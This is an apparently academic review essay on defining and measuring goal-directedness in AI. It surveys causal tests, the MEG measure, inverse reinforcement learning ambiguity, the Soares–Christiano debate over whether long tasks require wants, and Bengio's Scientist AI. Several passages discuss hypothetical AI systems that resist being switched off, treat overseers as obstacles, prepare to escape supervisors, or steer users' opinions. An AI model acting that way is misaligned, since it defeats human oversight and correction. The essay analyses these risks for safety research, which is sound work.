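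Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese on the right with a probability of 90%, and otherwise it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it meant to go 75% of the time and slides the other way the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Now suppose experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse learns this over many trials. The chances for left and right swap, so a mouse that is after cheese will start to choose left. It will also start to choose left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

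A further experiment tests whether the mouse's position is an end or a means. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is standing. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure made up of such experiments will correctly identify every decision and every goal in a system, given five assumptions. One is that any agents in the system always maximise expected utility, which is a demanding assumption for an animal such as a mouse. They tried the procedure on diagrams of AI systems rather than on running systems. One diagram showed a recommender rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. Other researchers had proposed this design to remove any incentive to change users' opinions. But if engineers fit the model to past clicks,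 a change in how recommendations affect people will change the model and therefore what the recommender does. By this test, the recommender may be steering people's opinions.

Systems that have finished learning often fail the test. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, so it isn't an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues say that a network which has finished reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, but that the network together with its training process is. In the warehouse, the lookup table fails the test, but the table plus a designer who would rerun the planner passes. People pass easily, since they can adapt when someone tells them what has changed. A language model that responded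 sensibly to the same news would presumably pass too, even with frozen weights.

The result also depends on which variables the experimenters include. Some reinforcement learning systems have a *critic*, which predicts the reward for each action, and an *actor*, which uses those predictions to pick an action. A detailed diagram of such a system contains two agents, one trying to predict accurately and the other trying to act on the predictions. A coarser diagram contains one agent, which is trying to get reward. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on how someone models the system. They also report that the procedure wrongly merges a human and a robot into a single agent when the two share a goal.

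### Is the policy better than a random one at something?

The causal test gives only a yes or a no. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a number that would be cheap to compute. They imagine two ways of generating policies. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is the ratio:

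G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward, then optimise) / P(π₀ | random policy)

Suppose a robot can be in one of two rooms. At each step it stays or moves to the other room, then gets a reward that depends on where it is. It has four possible policies, so a random choice gives each a probability of 1/4. If the rewards are chosen at random instead, one room will be better than the other, and the best policy is to go there and stay. The two policies that settle in a particular room therefore each have a probability of 1/2 of being best, so G = 2 for both. Always moving and always staying in the starting room are never the best policies, so G = 0 for both.

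Xu and Rivera also consider reward functions that give a reward in only a few states. A policy that does well on one of these may have to plan many steps ahead, so comparing it with policies for ordinary random rewards should show how far-sighted it is. This is the only proposal here that includes the condition about distant consequences.

Large environments have too many policies to count, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a given policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier assigns a probability of *q* to the more goal-directed one, the policy's goal-directedness score is G = q/(1 − q). For example, a probability of 90% gives a score of 9.

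The first test used 10,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how often a policy chose to stay in the same state. High-scoring policies did this less and tended to pass through states with more exits, which fits the idea that goal-directed systems keep their options open.

Next, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others from only one random token. They treated learning from one token as similar to rare rewards. A classifier using the models' internal activity could usually distinguish the two groups, even after training on a different set of maths problems, and it placed models that learned from ten tokens in between.

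This result shows that a classifier can recognise how a model was trained. It is much less clear that a model that learned from one token at a time is more goal-directed than one that learned from all of them. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the right scores are hard to establish, so they had little to check the classifier against.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) draws on Dennett's idea of prediction. It defines a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it optimises that function. The paper calls its measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG).

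A perfect optimiser is easy to predict, but few systems are perfect. So for each average level of utility that a system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. (*Entropy* is a measure of randomness.) This gives them a range of imperfect optimisers without any further assumptions about what kind of mistakes they make. They then find the one that best predicts the real policy π, and measure how much better it does than random guessing:

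MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|D|) ) ]

*m* ranges over the most random policies for the utility function U. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information the system has when it makes that decision, and |D| is the number of options. E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

Take a mouse that can see its cheese and goes either towards it or away from it. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. With a single decision, the most random policies have the form:

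m(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The number β represents how reliably the mouse gets what the utility function rewards. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β increases it goes towards the cheese more and more often. Some value of β gives any probability we like, so if the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, the best prediction is also *p*. (For 80%, β is the natural logarithm of 2.) With logarithms to base 2, which give the answer in bits, the formula becomes:

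MEG = p log₂(2p) + (1 − p) log₂(2(1 − p))

| How often the mouse chooses the cheese | Calculation | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 × log₂ 2 | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 | about 0.28 bits |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 | 0 bits |
| 0% | 1 × log₂ 2 | 1 bit |

(MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they report 0.69, 0.19 and 0 for the first three rows.) The score falls quickly, and a mouse that gets the cheese four times out of five scores just over a quarter of the maximum.

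In the last row, a mouse that never goes near the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. This looks odd, but MacDermott and colleagues argue that avoiding the cheese every time is no accident either. They add that anyone who dislikes this result could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

Doubling all the utilities leaves the MEG score unchanged, as it should, because the preferences stay the same. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. The warehouse robot chooses among four directions eight times on its way to the parcel, so it could score up to 16 bits, and more in a longer maze. Like Orseau and colleagues' method, MEG therefore measures how much evidence of a goal an observer has seen.

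When a system's goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues choose an outcome and search for the utility function over it that gives the highest goal-directedness score. They tested this in CliffWorld, a simulated grid where an agent must reach a corner while wind blows it towards a cliff. As they increased the share of random moves from 10% to 90%, the agent's score for the real reward fell from 2.4 to nearly 0. They then enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy each time. The score for the real reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since a larger target is easier to hit by accident, but the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went for the nearest goal squares, so "reach those squares" predicted its moves better than "reach any of the four".

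MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect next week only by affecting tomorrow, and it scores well for some outcome next week, then it must score at least as well for some outcome tomorrow. Researchers therefore don't have to watch a system for a week to find evidence of a goal. But they can't tell from a high score whether tomorrow's outcome is the system's goal or only a step towards it. Kenton and colleagues' experiments can distinguish these two cases.

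MacDermott and colleagues say MEG has three advantages over the causal test. It measures goal-directedness in degrees, a computer can calculate it for small environments, and it doesn't require anyone to label some variables in advance as "mechanisms" that a system might adapt to. They point out that the same mouse can pass or fail Kenton and colleagues' test depending on those labels.

MEG's biggest weakness is that it covers only situations in which someone has observed the system, so the planner and the lookup table get the same score in the original maze. MacDermott and colleagues suggest borrowing Kenton and colleagues' idea and measuring MEG under changed conditions, but they leave that for later work.

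The score also depends heavily on which outcomes are chosen. If the outcome is the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that any behaviour maximises some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. They instead measure goal-directedness towards other outcomes, such as where the agent ends up.

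### One behaviour, many goals

Even a perfect score for goal-directedness doesn't show what a system's goal is. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour, and there are nearly always many reward functions that fit. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding 10 to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change which action is best. More observations can also reduce the ambiguity, for instance observations of the warehouse robot after someone has moved the parcel.

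Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no amount of observation removes. It arises because we don't know how good a system is at getting what it wants. They split a system into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all of the system's reasoning, mistakes and biases. A pair fits the behaviour π if:

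p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. This is easy to prove, because one such planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

Opposite rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a mouse always chooses cheese over an empty dish. Perhaps cheese is worth 1 to it and the empty dish 0, and it picks the option with the highest reward. Or perhaps cheese is worth −1 and the empty dish 0, and it picks the option with the *lowest* reward. Both explanations predict that it will choose the cheese. If we move the cheese, or offer a choice between cheese and cake, their predictions will still match, because reversing both the rewards and the way the mouse chooses always leaves its choice unchanged.

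Which explanation is right makes no difference to predicting the mouse's current behaviour, but it matters if we want to help the mouse. It would also matter if the mouse became better at getting what it wants, because a mouse that loves cheese would keep eating it, while one that hates cheese would stop.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, meaning the one with the shortest computer program, hardly helps. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite, such as "it hates cheese and always does the opposite of what it wants", takes only two minus signs, even though the result sounds needlessly complicated. The shortest explanations are even worse, and include "it wants nothing and just behaves like this" and "it wants to do exactly what it does".

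They argue that a sensible account of a human being would be much longer than either of these, because it would have to list our biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to explain why. This part of the argument is informal, since nobody has written such an account, but it is hard to see how one could be short.

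An AI system that knows nothing about a person's reward function could serve that person badly. Whatever policy it follows, it would lose at least half as much on some reward function as the worst policy could. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning what people want requires assumptions that don't come from watching them, such as assumptions about which behaviour is roughly rational. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about each other's motives.

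The four measures above all make assumptions of this kind. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents maximise expected utility, and Xu and Rivera assume that agents come close to doing so. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent picks the best move apart from random slips. MEG also assumes a particular kind of randomness, but it allows β to be negative, so it can't distinguish the mouse that loves cheese from the one that hates it, and the mouse that always avoids cheese gets the maximum score.

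### Missing cheese, black holes and two mice

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Most of its examples are variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example.

If there is no cheese in the grid, no route is better than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any mouse could. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, unless the definition is qualified, it makes every system goal-directed towards everything that system can't affect. They also give the example of a stone that craves cheese but can't move, whose random behaviour is also its best behaviour.

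MEG already deals with both cases. When no action affects the utility, every policy achieves the same utility, and the most random of these policies is random guessing. The formula then compares random guessing with itself, which gives 0 even for a mouse that always runs left. MacDermott and colleagues prove this for any outcome that a system can't influence. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but it doesn't seem to be a problem, because nothing the mouse does there could be evidence either way. A mouse that wants cheese also gets 0, and we'd have to put cheese in the grid to find out that it wants it.

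Their next example replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the modeller records only whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, MEG is 0 again. If the modeller also records which way the mouse was going when it fell in, "fall in while going left" becomes a possible goal, and a mouse that always goes left gets a perfect score for it. Rajcic and Søgaard are right in this case that the answer depends on how the modeller formalises the situation.

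The problem of *granularity* is harder. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or just not to be hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how we can tell whether a system is pursuing a goal with *n* conditions or one with the same conditions plus another. Experiments can settle particular cases, for instance by offering the mouse cream cheese. But another condition can always be added, and MEG has no rule for where to stop. The CliffWorld results are a small example, since the agent's reward covered four squares but a narrower goal predicted its moves better.

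Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid. Both can smell the cheese, and they decide at the same moment where to go. If they are competing, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Even if one moves first, the other has to interpret that move, since a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. The causal diagrams behind MEG can't contain loops, such as two decisions that each depend on the other. Game theory offers ways to break these loops, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

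This objection holds, because we could treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings if its habits never changed, but not if the two are adapting to each other. Kenton and colleagues' diagrams handle this better in principle, since they allow one agent's decision rule to depend on another's. But their procedure still treats two mice that share a goal as a single agent.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't expect looking inside the system to help much. In a world where the only yellow things are cheese, a mouse might search for something yellow and have no concept of cheese. Two systems might also pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. To illustrate this, the researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained a *probe*, a small model for reading information out of a network, to tell from the weights which task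 each network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence, because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal, and a probe that fails on weights may still succeed on a network's activity, which is where Arghal and colleagues found their rough map of the maze.

They conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, and doesn't reveal a property of the system itself. The people who designed the measures had already conceded a good deal of this. Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability, and MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. But a score that depends on the observer's choices isn't arbitrary. Two people who choose the same grid, outcomes and utility function will both get 0.28 bits for a mouse that takes the cheese 80% of the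 time, even if they disagree about whether it really wants cheese. (Whether goals are ever more than a useful description is a philosophical question that comes up later.)

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions. For safety, though, they would rather observe AI systems in realistic simulations with many agents, without first deciding what any agent's goals are. They admit that people keep changing how they use AI systems, so simulating today's uses may reveal little about next year's.

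## Does solving long, difficult problems require wanting an outcome?

A measure of goal-directedness can't show whether a capable system has to be goal-directed. For a while, large language models seemed to be evidence that it doesn't. By 2023 they could write essays and working code, yet they didn't appear to want much, and some people asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects. He thought that their weakness at long tasks and their apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact.

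### Why long tasks might need wants

Soares says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This implies nothing about feelings or internal mechanisms. We wouldn't usually say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

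The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. A long task takes place in a world that is large, only partly visible and full of surprises, so nobody can work out the whole plan in advance.
2. A system that succeeds anyway must notice when something has gone wrong, find a way round it and head for the same target again. If each obstacle sent it off towards a new target, it would rarely reach the one it started with.
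3. A system that keeps doing this brings about one outcome despite obstacles, so it wants that outcome in the behaviourist sense.
4. We should therefore expect systems to get better at long tasks and to want things more at about the same time.

Most of the argument's substance is in the first step. Soares gives the example of biological research. Suppose a program had to write down, before its first experiment, what it would do after every possible result. Ten experiments with four possible results each can turn out in about a million ways. Some results would also require new concepts, so the program would have to develop concepts for findings that never occur. Running each experiment and thinking after seeing the result takes far less work. Similarly, a lookup table for every version of a small maze needs five billion entries because it must cover every case in advance.

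The next two steps are close to true by definition, and Soares calls the connection almost a tautology. Soares also claims that the outcome a system wants need not be the one people trained it or asked it to pursue, but acknowledges giving even less argument for this. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. A system that was very good at removing obstacles and had the wrong target might treat anyone who tried to switch it off as an obstacle. This alarming possibility doesn't follow from the four steps.

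### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky had defended a similar view in September 2021, in a series of online conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo thought AI systems might come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. For example, a program trained only to prove theorems might far surpass human mathematicians without having any goals about the real world. He argued that people pursue goals because evolution gave them emotions and rewards that push them to, and that a machine could lack these and still be very good at recognising patterns. In his write-up, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he starts by observing that researchers had already solved several of AI's "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected.

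Yudkowsky conceded that his picture of intelligence did not rule out a program that proves very hard theorems by combining a huge number of shallow patterns with a great deal of search. He thought science was different, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and choose experiments for their likely consequences, which is already a kind of planning. He argued that a system that had learned to do hard science would be very close to one that could pursue other outcomes in the world, just as a system that has learned to drive red cars could also drive blue ones, even if it never has.

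Ngo then suggested a system that writes plans for hypothetical situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed this might be somewhat safer, but replied that a working plan is a path to an outcome no matter who carries it out. Someone could describe the real world to the system as its next hypothetical, and one more line of code could connect its plans to machines. A speaker in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* likewise thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search for a plan, though people look for it in the AI that makes the decisions.

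This is a good reason to be careful with powerful plans, but it concerns what a system's output could do, not what the system itself does. If the warehouse planner printed its route and stopped, no parcel would move, and the planner would not act to change that.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3* defines wanting much as Soares had, as reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes while anticipating obstacles and adapting to change. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they suggest that harder problems require more persistence. An AI with good intuitions about drugs could perhaps cure Alzheimer's disease without much persistence, but curing cancer seems more likely to require it, and curing ageing more likely still. They say they don't know how hard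 a problem must be before persistence becomes necessary, but they doubt that any mind could match humanity's output in science and engineering without some.

### Asking for Y instead of X

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied most directly to Soares. His example is a system that is very good at answering the question "Which action would get the most X?" If we asked it again at every step, gave it the latest information and followed its advice, we would tend to get X despite surprises. But it would give equally good advice about Y if we asked about Y, so it isn't clear that the system wants X or anything else.

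A system is *retargetable* if someone can point it at a different outcome without rebuilding it, as with the warehouse planner and the language-model robot. Questioning the system repeatedly also removes the need to plan everything in advance, which is impossible, because the system only has to recommend the next action each time.

Christiano accepts that language models already meet Soares's definition of wanting once someone gives them a task and a way to act, because they suggest ways to do the task and suggest others when something goes wrong. But the arguments about AI risk depend on a stronger kind of wanting, one that people can't control or test for. If a system wants whatever its prompt specifies, its user can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Christiano objects that Soares's case depends on using "want" in two senses. In the behaviourist sense, a system that completes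 a long task wanted to complete it by definition, but that definition doesn't imply that a system which wants something will undermine safety measures to get it.

Christiano expects some future systems to want things. He thinks a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is fairly likely to want reward itself, or something that reliably went along with reward during training. But that would result from how people train the system and how competent it becomes, and has little to do with the length of its tasks.

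Soares's defenders answered that a system still wants something even if people can read and change what it wants. They would first establish that long tasks require wanting, and only then ask whether people will be able to control it. That is reasonable, but it makes the four-step argument much less worrying than it first sounded. They also pointed out that a system can advise on Y without wanting Y and still want something. A person who explains how someone might destroy the world doesn't want to destroy it, but probably does want to answer the question, to be helpful or to get paid. The comparison with people can't settle whether the same holds for a machine that answers questions, because that is what the two sides disagree about.

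### Who wants the outcome?

Other critics argued that a system as a whole can pursue a long-term goal even if the AI within it does not. Suppose a company wants an AI to carry out a six-month project. Every hour, a person reviews what the AI has done and rates how useful it looks for the project, and training uses only those ratings. The AI may learn to care about nothing beyond the next rating. Together, the people and the AI still work toward the six-month target, much as a firm can carry out a ten-year plan with employees who think mainly about this week.

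A defender of Soares replied that such a firm does contain many wants, because its employees want to please their managers, who want to please theirs. The critics agreed, but said that none of these has to be a want for the long-run outcome, and that a system's danger depends a lot on how far ahead its wants extend. A machine that only wants a good rating by three o'clock has less reason to spend months preparing to escape its supervisors. The critics also acknowledged that reviewers may misjudge which actions will turn out well in six months, and the AI would then do the project less well. But training on the final results would be very expensive, because each attempt would take half a year.

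Another reply is that a system can be able to pursue goals without having a fixed one. A person can take up almost any goal for an afternoon or a year without making it the purpose of their life. Similarly, a system can search for ways to reach an outcome as a subroutine, which it runs when a task requires it and then stops. The General Problem Solver (GPS) worked this way, keeping its methods from one problem to the next but not its goals.

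### A chess program and its off switch

Both sides use chess programs as an example. A strong chess program reaches checkmate against almost any defence its opponent tries. Soares counts this as wanting, up to a point. But the program does nothing to stop an opponent from knocking over the board, swapping two pieces or refusing to make the program's moves for it. It also doesn't resist being switched off when it is winning.

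One critic argued that this creates a dilemma. If the program wants to win, a system can want something and pose no danger. If it doesn't, a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

Soares can accept the first half, because wanting in the behaviourist sense comes in degrees. The program persists against every obstacle it can represent, but its world consists of 64 squares and the pieces on them. It has no concept of a plug and no move that would protect one, unlike a robot whose model of the world includes its off switch and which can push people away from it. So the example shows that skill at planning doesn't by itself extend a system's wants beyond the world it plans in. It is much less reassuring about an agent that works on real computers, which may be able to discover and change the means of stopping it.

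Even then, an agent may not need to resist. Another of Soares's readers pointed out that a system which completes a task with a given probability has to overcome only the common obstacles. To succeed 99% of the time, it must deal with anything that would otherwise stop it in more than 1% of cases. If people switch the warehouse robot off on one trip in a thousand, it can be 99% reliable without ever trying to stop them. Soares's argument implies that a system will persist against the usual obstacles in its task. Whether it will also resist people who try to switch it off depends on how it has learned to generalise.

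### A theorem about world models

Some of Soares's readers hoped for mathematical support. One mentioned the good regulator theorem of 1970, which supposedly proves that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem shows only that the controller's policy must be deterministic under strong assumptions, which is true even of a policy that takes the same action in every situation.

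They prove something more substantial. "World model" has many meanings, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists, from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
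- The agent sees the whole state and does not choose at random.
- The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the wet corridor makes the warehouse robot skid, harmlessly, on 10% of its trips, and we want to find this out from the robot's choices alone. We ask it to drive through the corridor 100 times and either skid *at most* r times or skid *more than* r times, whichever it chooses. If r is 3, a good robot will attempt "more than 3", since it will probably skid about ten times. If r is 20, it will attempt "at most 20". We raise r by one at a time and see from the robot's actions which alternative it is attempting. It will switch at around 10, so we can infer that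 the chance of a skid is about 10%. We can repeat this for every action in every state to get the complete model.

If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the 10% chance of a skid, this gives:

| The robot's chance of success, compared with the best possible | Up to 101 sub-goals | Up to 10,001 sub-goals |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 4.5 percentage points | 0.45 points |
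| At least 10% | 13.4 points | 1.3 points |

Even a rather poor agent must therefore encode an accurate model if it can handle very long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only has to get the next step right need not encode a model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly observed and random settings, and to less general agents.

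So long-range competence does require a system, or at least its policy, to contain knowledge about the world. The agent in the theorem gets its goal from whoever is asking, and the proof works only because the same agent responds to one goal after another. An agent that headed for the parcel whatever anyone asked would not meet the last assumption. The theorem allows an agent to have a further goal of its own, such as pleasing the person who asks, but gives no reason to expect one. It also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. A lookup table with an entry for every goal and every history would contain a world model in this sense, because anyone could work out the probabilities from its entries.

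### Agents that work for a day

Christiano complained that Soares's view made no clear predictions. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who held the opposing view, made some. Turner predicted that AI would do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without general goal-directedness that carried over between situations. Turner gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that would win at least half of blind comparisons with random novels from an American bookshop. If AI could do this, Turner was 85% confident that an AI as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Someone objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", which was nearly the whole disagreement. Turner suggested asking a sample of AI researchers how much a system seemed to want things.

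Software gives a clearer test than novels. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it succeeds at half the time, measured by how long they take a person. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it has doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 35-fold every three years. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

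These agents do what Soares said they would have to do. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes their work as a loop in which the agent compares the current state with its goal, acts, looks at the result and compares again. When agents fail at long tasks, it is often because they lose track of the goal. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that take one reasonable step after another but never check an early assumption, such as which folder they are working in, and drift from the goal. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also reports more drift as tasks get longer. In 2021, Ngo imagined a similar agent that could do experiments for a few days but would forget what it was doing if it ran for a month.

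However, the goal in that loop comes from the prompt and changes with the next one. Training on office work made agents better at programming, so the skill of keeping to a target seems to carry over to other kinds of work even when the target changes, much as Yudkowsky's driver can switch from red cars to blue.

Turner also expected most of this agency to come from the scaffold, which can prompt a model to plan, criticise its plan, act and start again. That was partly right. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, finds that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can complete, and that a better scaffold lets the same model complete longer ones. *Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes an agent that works for days on an assigned objective and then stops from one with a persistent drive that affects its behaviour across tasks. It proposes an architecture that would add such a drive,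 which would have little point if the ability to work for days already produced one.

Soares was right that a system must keep returning to one outcome for a day to do a day's work. But Christiano and Turner were right that it doesn't need an outcome it pursues in every situation, because people use the same model for thousands of different tasks.

Evidence from long tasks doesn't settle what happens with harder problems, because the hours a task takes are a poor measure of how many surprises it contains. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions a benchmark in which agents use more than 20 million tokens while making only simple decisions. A day of programming, with error messages and automatic tests, is also much more orderly than curing ageing.

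Success at these tasks also doesn't show that an agent's goals come only from the prompt. Researchers have to test that separately. In 2023, some of Soares's critics were optimistic because they had in mind agents whose persistence came from scaffolds that people had designed and could understand. They said they would be less reassured if most of an agent's ability came from large amounts of reinforcement learning instead. One of Soares's defenders expected developers to find that kind of training too profitable to resist.

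## Can a system be useful if it only makes predictions?

Even if developers can't resist training agents by reinforcement learning, they may still want powerful systems that don't act at all. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Yoshua Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, as an idealised scientist would. Yann LeCun disagreed. In an online post reproduced in the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are unsafe, but thought this was because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within safety limits.

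Bengio answered that he opposes implicit and uncontrolled goals, not all goals. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), he had already attributed the danger to capable systems whose goals nobody chose.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "objective". A weather model has a training objective, which is to reduce the error in its forecasts. But the finished model doesn't work towards rain or sunshine, or even towards accurate forecasts. If a sensor breaks, the model issues a bad forecast and does nothing to get the sensor repaired. It has no goal about the world, yet people find it useful. LeCun's claim is therefore true if "objective" includes a training objective, and false if it means an outcome that the system itself works towards. The forecast is useful only if somebody has a goal, such as staying dry, but that can be the person using it.

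### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio calls his design *Scientist AI*, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages.

First, software rewrites the training data so that every statement in it is true. If the warehouse's night manager writes in the log that the left-hand corridor is dry, the dataset records that the manager wrote this, with the date and source. Only direct measurements (such as a moisture sensor's reading), computed results and proofs go in as plain facts. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can be recorded as a true statement that someone said it.

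A neural network, the *predictor*, then learns to estimate how probable one statement is, given others. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability you get by starting with a broad initial estimate, called a prior, and updating it on the whole dataset by Bayes' rule. Whenever the data record that someone claimed X, the network has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations.

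Suppose the corridor is dry on 70% of nights. The manager writes "dry" on 95% of dry nights and, in a hurry to get home, on 40% of wet ones. After reading the note, the predictor should calculate:

P(dry | note) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.85

A language model trained on the log would learn to write "dry" about 79% of the time, because the manager does. The predictor could also give that figure if someone asked what the manager would write. But if someone asked about the corridor itself, it should answer 85%, and its explanation of the note should include the manager's wish to go home as a fact about the manager. Bengio worries that ordinary language models learn to imitate such wishes along with the writing.

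For harder questions, a second component, the *Explainer*, generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor gives each statement a probability and averages over several explanations.

Most importantly, Bengio and colleagues require training to be *consequence-invariant*, which means that nothing in it rewards the predictor for what happens after people read its answers. Updates depend only on the prior and a dataset that the developers fixed in advance. Developers may not even choose between two versions of the network by comparing the errors each makes after release, though they can add later events to the dataset for a future training run.

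The last stage is a scaffold, ordinary code that determines how the system uses the predictions. It includes a *guardrail*, which uses the predictor to estimate how likely harm is if the system answers and if it doesn't. If the chance of an injury is 0.1% without an answer and 0.5% with one, answering makes an injury five times as likely. If the designers allow the risk to double at most, the system withholds the answer.

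Developers who want an agent can extend the scaffold. It could use the predictor to estimate how likely each of several routes is to get the parcel delivered, reject the dangerous ones and send the best of the rest to the motors. The goal of delivering the parcel would then be a line of code that people can read, as in the warehouse planner. Fortune (2026) describes the same division between a core model that has no agenda and more capable systems that developers build on top of it and constrain.

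### Why Bengio expects dangerous predictors to be rare

A network trained only to predict might still acquire a goal by accident. Bengio argues that this is unlikely because random behaviour rarely achieves anything difficult. Suppose that in the board game Go only one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a player needs 100 good moves to win. Random play then wins with a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio measures the agency needed to win by the negative logarithm of this probability, about 664 bits. To cause a catastrophe on purpose, a predictor would have to make many false statements that fit together, such as rating every step of a harmful plan as safe. Very few possible predictors would do that.

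Rarity alone isn't much comfort, since programs that win at Go are just as rare and developers train them routinely. They can do so because training rewards winning. Bengio's argument therefore needs the rule about training as well, and Bengio and colleagues combine the two in a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

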